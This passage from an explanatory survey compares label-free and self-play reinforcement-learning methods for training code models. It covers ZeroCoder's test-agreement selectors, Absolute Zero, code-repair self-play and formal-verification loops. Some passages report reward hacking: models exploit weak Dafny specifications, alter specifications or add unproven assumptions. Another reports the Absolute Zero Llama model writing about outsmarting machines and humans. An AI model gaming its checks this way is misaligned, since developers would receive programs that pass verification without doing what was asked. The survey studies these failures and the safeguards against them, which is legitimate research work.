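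| Three with the misreading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix has rank 2, so the problem passes the filter. MaxPass chooses the wrong programs because they pass three tests and the correct ones pass two. CodeT also chooses the wrong programs, because it scores their group 3 × 3 = 9 and the correct group 2 × 2 = 4. More samples would not help if the model kept writing programs in the same proportions, because both scores would grow at the same rate.

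B4 ranks the wrong answer even further ahead. Choosing the two correct programs implies that the other three passed invalid tests in six out of six attempts, which B4 treats as almost impossible, while choosing those three implies only two such passes. B4(4,3) therefore scores the wrong group about 6 × 10¹⁸ times as high as the correct one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a misread problem can break their assumption in this way.

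The mistake then affects both the coder and the tester. GRPO gives each of the three wrong programs an advantage of +0.82 and each of the two correct ones −1.22. The stand-in for the reference solution must be one of the wrong programs, so the tester gets no agreement reward for its valid test, `count([5], 5) == 1`, and the full agreement reward for each of its two false tests.

The mutation score makes this worse. The stand-in contains the comparison `x < n`, and a common alteration changes `<` to `<=`, which makes the program correct. The altered copy fails both false tests and passes the valid test `count([1, 9], 5) == 1`, so the tester gets extra reward for false tests that reject a correct program.

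A more exact calculation would not fix B4. As a shortcut, B4 treats all the programs in a group as correct together instead of calculating the probability that each one is correct. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, did the full calculation on 1,345 passing matrices from a 7B model. Using it changed none of the 4,035 selections at three common settings of B4, including (4,3) and (5,3).

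Cai also proves that the passing matrix may not contain enough information for any selector. Consider two situations, each with many programs and two tests:

| | Correct programs | Tests | Chance that a wrong program passes each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation | 96% | Both valid | 50% |
| Second situation | 1% | Both invalid | 99% |

In both situations, 97% of programs pass both tests on average, and each of the other three patterns accounts for 1%. The matrices look the same, but the correct programs are in the large group in the first situation and among those that fail both tests in the second. A selector that picks the large group is right 99% of the time in the first situation and never in the second. For any rule that uses only the matrix, the success rates in the two situations add up to at most 99%.

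The second situation is a severe shared error. It may be rare, and a selector that assumes it is absent will usually do well. But when that assumption is wrong, the error cannot be detected from the matrix during training.

All three selectors also pick programs even when every program is wrong. Chen and colleagues assume that at least one program is correct, which is often false on hard problems. On 774 of Cai's 1,345 matrices, none of the 16 programs passed all the held-out tests that had been run. ZeroCoder samples only eight programs, so if each has a 5% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong 66% of the time. ZeroCoder then rewards the coder for wrong programs.

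### Results without labels

Fan and colleagues report a coding average over six sets of problems: LiveCodeBench, MBPP, CodeForces and three difficulty levels of APPS. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct:

| Training of the 7B model | Coding average |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7 |
| Coder only, on fixed generated tests | 31.1 |
| Coder only, on fresh tests from a tester with no training of its own | 32.9 |
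| ZeroCoder with MaxPass | 35.1 |
| ZeroCoder with CodeT | 36.3 |
| ZeroCoder with B4(5,3) | 36.3 |
| ZeroCoder with B4(4,3) | 39.8 |

The simplest way of training on the model's own tests made it worse, while ZeroCoder improved it with every selector. The other models followed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 18.0 to 17.1 with fixed tests and 16.6 with fresh ones, but rose to between 18.8 and 20.2 with ZeroCoder. Qwen3-4B fell slightly from 30.4 to 29.6 with fixed tests and 30.3 with fresh ones, but rose to between 33.5 and 34.6 with ZeroCoder.

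Fan and colleagues conclude that the tester has to improve along with the coder. Their comparison with coder-only runs doesn't fully support this, because those runs also lack a selector. They reward a program only if it passes every test, so one invalid test leaves every correct program unrewarded. Between 69% and 84% of the untrained 7B model's tests were valid, depending on the benchmark. If errors were independent, all eight tests would be valid between 5% and 26% of the time. Using a selector with an untrained tester would have shown how much of the gain comes from the selector and how much from training the tester.

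The tester did improve at 7B in mutation score, which rose from 6.2% to between 15% and 20% on LiveCodeBench and from 14.6% to about 36% on MBPP. But the share of valid tests on LiveCodeBench fell from 84.4% to between 68% and 75% with three of the four selectors, and rose only with CodeT, to 91.3%. Some decline is understandable because harder tests are more difficult to get right, but invalid tests make the next selection less reliable.

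For the 4B model, the mutation scores hardly changed but the coder gained three to four points, so better tests are unlikely to explain the gain. Training the tester may instead have kept the shared model from getting worse at writing tests. In the coder-only run with fresh tests, its test accuracy fell from 99.4% to 81.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 72.4% to 59.4% on MBPP.

The 4B model probably reached 99.4% by copying the worked examples in LiveCodeBench's problem statements. Before any training, it wrote almost perfect tests for LiveCodeBench but made many mistakes in its tests for MBPP, even though it solves MBPP problems much more easily. If the APPS statements used for training also contained examples with their outputs, the tester could have copied those too, which would have given the loop a few trusted tests. Chen and colleagues removed such examples for CodeT, including those in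 APPS. The ZeroCoder paper doesn't mention removing them, and its prompt tells the coder not to test its program on "the sample inputs". "Label-free" may therefore mean only that the loop never used the dataset's own solutions and hidden tests.

### Choosing a selector without labels

ZeroCoder's best label-free result at 7B is 39.8, a relative improvement of 14.5% over the untrained model. It used the selector B4(4,3), which someone without labels would not have known to choose. The average over the four selectors is 36.9, an improvement of about 6%. CodeT did best at 1.5B and was level with B4(4,3) at 4B. At 7B, CodeT produced the best tester, so the choice of selector depends on whether the coder or the tester matters more.

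The data available in the training loop can't show which selector is best. Each selector defines its own winners, so a higher reward may only mean that the selector picks larger groups.

Fan and colleagues also found that a selector's quality changes during training. At several points in each run, they took 300 training problems and measured the share of selected programs that failed the official tests. With fixed selectors, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose. They call this *selector drift* and attribute it to the fixed assumptions in each rule. MaxPass, for example, relies on most tests being valid, and B4's settings imply particular rates of correct programs and accidental passes. These rates change as the model learns.

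Another possible cause is that rewarding agreement makes the model's mistakes more uniform, which would make selection harder under any settings. Either way, measuring drift requires trusted tests, so a fully label-free run could not detect it.

### Recalibration on ten labelled problems

To counter drift, Fan and colleagues adjust B4 during training, using ten problems that come with reference solutions and trusted tests. Before each training step:

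1. The current model writes new programs and tests for the ten problems.
2. The loop runs B4 on the resulting matrices with 80 combinations of β₀ and α, from 1 to 10⁹ and from 1 to 10⁷.
3. It keeps the combination whose selected programs pass the trusted tests on the most problems, and uses it for that step.

This takes about 11 seconds of a 574-second step. (Running programs on tests takes 273 seconds and the altered copies take another 205, so most of ZeroCoder's cost is in execution rather than in the language model.)

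The ten problems are also part of the training set, where the reference solutions and trusted tests determine the rewards. For a fair comparison, Fan and colleagues gave the same ten problems to the fixed selectors, which used them only for these rewards. The 7B coding averages were:

| Selector | No labels | Ten labelled problems |
|---|---|---|
| MaxPass | 35.1 | 36.1 |
| CodeT | 36.3 | 37.4 |
| B4(4,3) | 39.8 | 37.1 |
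| B4(5,3) | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| Recalibrated B4 | Not possible | 42.2 |

Recalibration beat the best fixed selector with the same labels by 4.8 points for the 7B model, 2.0 for the 4B model and 1.4 for the 1.5B model. Its scores were 35.8 for the 4B model and 21.1 for the 1.5B model.

These differences need caution because the paper reports only one run per setting. The best available hint of how much results vary by chance is the comparison between training with ten labelled problems and with none. The ten problems make up only about 1% of the training set, so the two columns are almost repeats of the same experiment. In the B4(4,3) row, the score dropped by 2.7 points when the ten problems were added, though adding correct rewards should not make a model worse. Over all three models, eight of the twelve fixed-selector runs scored lower with the ten labelled problems than without them, and the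 average size of the change, up or down, was about one point.

By that standard, the label-free gains at 7B with MaxPass, CodeT and B4(5,3), which range from 0.4 to 1.6 points, are too small to trust individually. B4(4,3)'s score of 39.8 may have been partly luck. But all 24 runs with fixed selectors, with and without the ten labelled problems, scored above the untrained model. That is hard to explain by noise alone, so some improvement is likely, though its size is uncertain.

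The same applies to recalibration, which came first at all three sizes. Its 2.4-point lead over the label-free B4(4,3) run at 7B is less certain. Two of the APPS sets have only 60 problems each but count as much as the larger sets in the coding average, so one problem in either moves that average by 0.28 points. Six such problems account for about two thirds of the lead.

It is also unclear why recalibration works. With ten problems, each of the 80 combinations gets a score from 0 to 10, so many must tie. Using 50 or 100 labelled problems made little difference, which suggests precise settings are not essential. A run that chose a combination at random at each step would show how much the labels contribute.

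Recalibration can't correct every shared error. In the example with "at most n", the formula favors the three wrong programs under all 80 combinations, by a factor of at least 4.7. The ten labelled problems can show how often the model's programs and tests are wrong in general, but not which group is wrong on a particular unlabelled problem.

### The altered copies and full supervision

Fan and colleagues measured the mutation score's contribution by removing it from the tester's reward and keeping everything else, including recalibration. The 7B coder's average fell from 42.2 to 35.3, only 0.6 points above the untrained model. The drops were smaller for the 4B coder (35.8 to 33.3) and the 1.5B coder (21.1 to 19.2). Even allowing for noise, the 7B result suggests that most of the gain at that size depends on rewarding tests for catching faults.

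One task, grouping consecutive duplicates in a list, shows what the reward encourages. The untrained 7B model wrote tests with only ordinary lists. After ZeroCoder training, the model added a test with an empty list, which would crash the untrained model's program.

Fan and colleagues also trained each model with reference solutions and trusted tests for every problem:

| Model | Untrained | Label-free ZeroCoder | Ten labelled problems, recalibrated | Full supervision |
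|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.0 | 18.8–20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| 4B | 30.4 | 33.5–34.6 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| 7B | 34.7 | 35.1–39.8 | 42.2 | 43.2 |

With ten labelled problems, ZeroCoder scored within about a point of full supervision at every model size, and slightly above it at 4B. The lead at 4B is probably noise, because correct labels should be at least as good as a selector's estimates. The one-point deficit at 7B is no larger than the typical change between near-repeats.

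The comparison may still understate what full supervision can do. The supervised runs seem to have used the same filtered problems, which Fan and colleagues chose by the rank of a matrix because they assumed no labels were available. With labels for all 5,000 problems, a developer could instead keep those that the model solves on only some attempts, including many that the rank filter discards.

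## Absolute Zero and code repair, where running a program supplies the answer

ZeroCoder's tasks describe in words what a program should do. Running a program shows what it does but not whether it meets that description, so ZeroCoder can only estimate which programs are correct. Some training loops avoid this problem by using questions about existing programs, which can be answered by running them.

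### Questions about what a program does

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model to invent such questions and answer them. The model proposes a program p and an input i, and a Python interpreter computes the output o = p(i). Here is a three-line program of the kind it might propose:

```python
def count(xs, n):
    small = [x for x in xs if x < n]
    return len(small)
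```

For the list [1, 5, 9] and n = 5, it returns 1. The loop can turn a program, its inputs and its outputs into three kinds of question:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output. The right answer is 1.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 1, find an input that produces it. The list [3, 8] with n = 4 is as good as the original input, because the loop runs the program on the proposed input and compares only the outputs.
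- **Induction:** given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. The loop tests the new program on further inputs that it held back.

Suppose whoever wrote `count` wanted the number of elements that are *at most* n. Then the program has a bug and should have returned 2. The deduction question's label, 1, is still correct, because the task is to predict what this program returns. As in ProgramGym, the existing program defines the right answer, so the loop needs neither a reference solution nor trusted tests.

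The loop accepts a proposed program if it runs without an error, returns something, uses no packages from a list of risky ones and gives the same output on two runs. Two runs won't catch every random program, since one that returns a coin flip would pass half the time. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. For proposing a question, it gets 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none do. A question it solves in two of eight attempts gets 0.75. Zhao and colleagues supplied one starting program, which returns its input.

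They tested the trained models on problems that ask for a program from a description in words:

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% → 71.3% | 65.3% → 69.1% | 17.5% → 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80.5% → 83.5% | 69.3% → 69.6% | 19.9% → 31.7% |

The LiveCodeBench gains are substantial, but the gains on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are small. Each model gave one answer per problem, so the coder's gains amount to five more problems solved on HumanEval+ and about one more on MBPP+. Averaged over the three benchmarks, a 3B coder gained 3.7 points, a 14B coder 3.6 and Llama-3.1-8B 3.1. Mathematics scores rose more, by 10.9 points for the plain 7B model and 15.2 for the 7B coder.

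Absolute Zero's 7B coder finished with a coding average of 61.6%, just ahead of the 61.3% for CodeR1, the best comparison model trained on human-curated coding problems. Each gained 5.0 points from a different starting point. This is a good result for self-play without outside problems, but the training may not have taught the models much that was new. Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7B model averages 56.3% on code and 37.0% on mathematics, while the plain 7B model reached 55.2% and 38.4% through self-play. Since even random rewards have raised Qwen2.5's mathematics scores, the smaller gain on Llama is probably better evidence that the questions helped.

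Zhao and colleagues also noticed some worrying reasoning from the Llama model, which once wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such training loops still need oversight, even if nobody has to write the tasks.

### Breaking working code and repairing it

In code repair, a model introduces a bug into a working program and then learns to fix it. The original program proves that a solution exists, and running its tests shows whether a repair works. This method still needs a reference solution and trusted tests, but each pair can yield many training tasks.

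In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct this way on 900 tasks from BigCodeBench. For each task, the model writes four faulty versions of the reference solution and attempts four repairs of each. A faulty version is valid if it runs and fails at least one test. The model gets the full reward for a valid version if one, two or three of the repairs succeed, so it learns to write bugs that it can fix only some of the time. The faulty versions start from trusted code, unlike ZeroCoder's altered copies, which come from a program that may already be wrong.

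The tests can show that an edit broke the program, but not that it resembles a mistake anyone would make. As training continued, the model increasingly produced bugs that were hard but unrealistic. It kept getting better at repairing its own bugs, but its repairs of realistic bugs improved at first and then got worse, especially on bugs written by people.

To counter this, Choi and colleagues collected 900 reference bugs as an anchor. Some came from people, some from people editing a model's faulty program, and the rest from two models' failed attempts at the tasks. When the model practises repairs, training replaces some of the invented bugs with reference bugs. It also gives invented bugs a higher reward if the edit resembles the reference edits, as measured by a separate code-embedding model.

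The table shows the share of bugs repaired at the first attempt, on 127 new tasks with one bug from each source:

| Source of the bugs | No training | Repair only, with reference bugs | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Human-edited model code | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 7B errors | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b errors | 7.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
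| Average | 25.8% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

The anchor helped most with errors made by models, raising the number of successful repairs on the Qwen errors from 11 to 27. On bugs written by humans, it beat ordinary self-play by less than two bugs. Each use of the anchor alone added less than two points to the self-play average, while both together added seven.

The table doesn't show the decline on human bugs, because Choi and colleagues used realistic bugs from 81 other tasks to choose which saved version of each model to test. They probably picked a version of the self-play model from before most of the decline, which someone without realistic bugs could not have done. In another comparison in the paper, self-play scores only 31.7% on human bugs and 20.9% on average, and the paper doesn't explain why these figures differ from the table's. On those figures, the anchor adds about 15 points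 instead of seven.

The anchored model also did better on DebugBench, a separate set of 1,340 faulty Python programs. It repaired 60.3% of them, compared with 58.7% for the model trained with ordinary self-play and 55.0% for the untrained model.

### Repair in whole repositories

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues at Meta, 2025) applies the same idea to whole repositories with a 32B model. The model receives a repository with its dependencies installed and has to work out how to run the tests. It then breaks the code and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. When it switches to repairing the code, it sees the test changes in reverse, which show what behavior it must restore, but no written description of the bug.

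Before using a bug, the loop runs several checks:

- The chosen tests must pass on the original code.
- Some of them must fail once the bug is in place.
- Weakening the tests must hide some of those failures.
- Restoring any one of the changed files must make at least one failing test pass, so that every changed file contributes to the bug.

Failed repairs can become new bugs, which gives the model practice on mistakes that arose during real attempts.

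Wei and colleagues say the method needs no human-written issues or test commands. But it relies on human-written code and the repository's existing tests, since the loop restores the original test files before grading a repair. If the original code has a bug that its tests enforce, the model has to restore that bug to pass.

The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, about five times the benchmark's typical standard error of two points, and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 repository problems. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written issues and tests from the same repositories. Both benchmarks describe the problem in words, so these gains are the strongest evidence that practice on execution-checked tasks carries over to requests from people. Wei and colleagues attribute the gains to better programming, because the training contained no issue descriptions.

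The instructions for creating bugs mattered here too. When Wei and colleagues asked for bugs without further instructions, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and learned the least. It did better when they told it to delete substantial pieces of code, and better still when it could also undo past changes from the project's history. The more specific instructions keep the bugs closer to real development work without requiring a collection of reference bugs, but they limit the kinds of bug the model can invent.

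Even when the answers are correct, the questions may not be useful. Wei and colleagues point out that a model could keep its questions at the ideal difficulty by varying only one thing, such as the length of the numbers in a multiplication problem. Every answer would be right, but the model would learn little beyond multiplication. They say Absolute Zero has the same weakness, and recommend basing the questions on varied real code and stopping self-play before it settles into such a strategy.

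### Replacing tests with a proof

Tests check a program on a limited number of inputs. A program verifier tries to prove that the program is correct on all of them. It needs a formal specification, which states in logic which inputs the program must handle and what must be true of its output. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the specification could have three parts:

1. The list contains at least one number.
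2. Every number in the list is at most the result.
3. Some number in the list equals the result.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds a self-play loop around Verus, a verifier for Rust. The loop starts with 274 specifications and the model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. In each round, the model attempts every specification ten times, writing both a program and the hints Verus needs to complete the proof. The loop trains the model on the solutions Verus accepts, then generates new specifications aimed at different levels of difficulty.

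| Training of the 3B model | MBPP-Verified pass@1 | HumanEval-Verified pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting specifications only | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Self-play | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Self-play without checking solutions | 11.3% | 7.8% |

These are averages over five runs on specifications not in the starting set. Without the verifier, inventing new problems helped little or not at all, so most of the gain depended on knowing which solutions were right.

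A verifier is more reliable when it accepts a program than when it rejects one. A program that Verus accepts meets the specification, but Verus can fail to find a proof for a correct program. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained only on accepted solutions and did not penalise the rest. ERPO instead learns mainly from rejected programs.

### Whether the specification says what was wanted

If the third part of the specification above is missing, a program can return the largest integer that Rust's 32-bit type can hold, whatever the list contains. Every number in the list is at most that result, so the proof is valid, but the program is useless. In a self-play loop, such a specification is an easy exercise, but if it is meant to describe what a person asked for, the wrong program passes verification.

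In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), reinforcement learning on tasks derived from APPS and written for the Dafny verifier raised the verified reward of open models from 2.2% to 58.1%. Part of the increase came from models exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work after feedback from the verifier, and the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs differ in both tasks and method, so the figures don't show how much of the first gain came from exploiting weak specifications.

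A model can also cheat by changing the specification or by adding an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models from 1.7B to 35B parameters with a separate check that penalises both. On SWE-Proof, which pairs real repository issues with formal specifications, the share of unseen tasks with a verified program rose from 56.3% to 100%. When the agent also had to fix the repository itself, the share of fixes that passed the project's hidden tests rose less, from 59.6% to 72.5%. The proof covers a separate Python model of the required behaviour, so the gap between 100% and 72.5% could come from errors in transferring the solution to the repository, gaps in the specification or overly strict tests.

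Someone still has to translate the request into a specification, and models often get this wrong. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked six models to write specifications for 581 programming problems described in words. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right. Other leading models scored 51.1–57.8% and open models 21.5–25.5%. Models often failed to write a correct specification even when they could write a correct program for the same problem.

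In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A faulty specification requires only that the number appear at the position returned. For the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], it accepts position 3, although the first 20 is at position 1 (counting from zero). To find such mistakes, they ran the specifications on official contest tests and on inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that these tests caught, so checking the specification still requires trusted tests.

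Deriving the specification from existing code is no safer. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines cases in which a model saw a faulty program and wrote a specification that the program satisfied. In one set of results for GPT-5.4-mini, the faulty code had misled the model in 17 cases, and the specification was merely too weak in 12. In a second set, the counts were 21 and 13.

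### What these tasks leave untrained

None of these loops reliably rewards a model for turning a description in words into the right program. Absolute Zero's induction questions come closest, because they include a description, but the model writes that description itself and the loop doesn't check it. If the description of `count` uses "at most n" where the program uses "less than n", the expected outputs still come from the program. A solver that follows the description will fail on a held-back input such as [5, 5] with n = 5, where the expected output is 0, and training will push it towards "less than n" despite the description.

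The descriptions seem to have contributed little to Absolute Zero's gains. With the plain 7B model, training on deduction questions alone raised the coding average from 52.0% to 54.6%, while training on all three kinds of question raised it to 55.2%. Most of the improvement on problems described in words therefore came from learning to predict what programs return, which probably made the model better at reasoning about code.

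Related programming skills don't always improve together, though. When Choi and colleagues trained their 7B model to write programs from descriptions, its success rate on that task rose from 21.7% to 31.8%, but its repair rate fell on three of the four bug sources and didn't change on the fourth. They don't report whether training on repair helps the model write programs from descriptions.

Wei and colleagues doubt that self-play alone can improve a model's understanding of human language. Two roles that only have to communicate with each other can drift from the ordinary meanings of words, and the reward would not correct this. Wei and colleagues also left written bug descriptions out of their training, partly because the quality of such text is hard to check automatically. A model could answer every deduction and abduction question in Absolute Zero correctly and still misread "at most n"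 in a request as "fewer than n".
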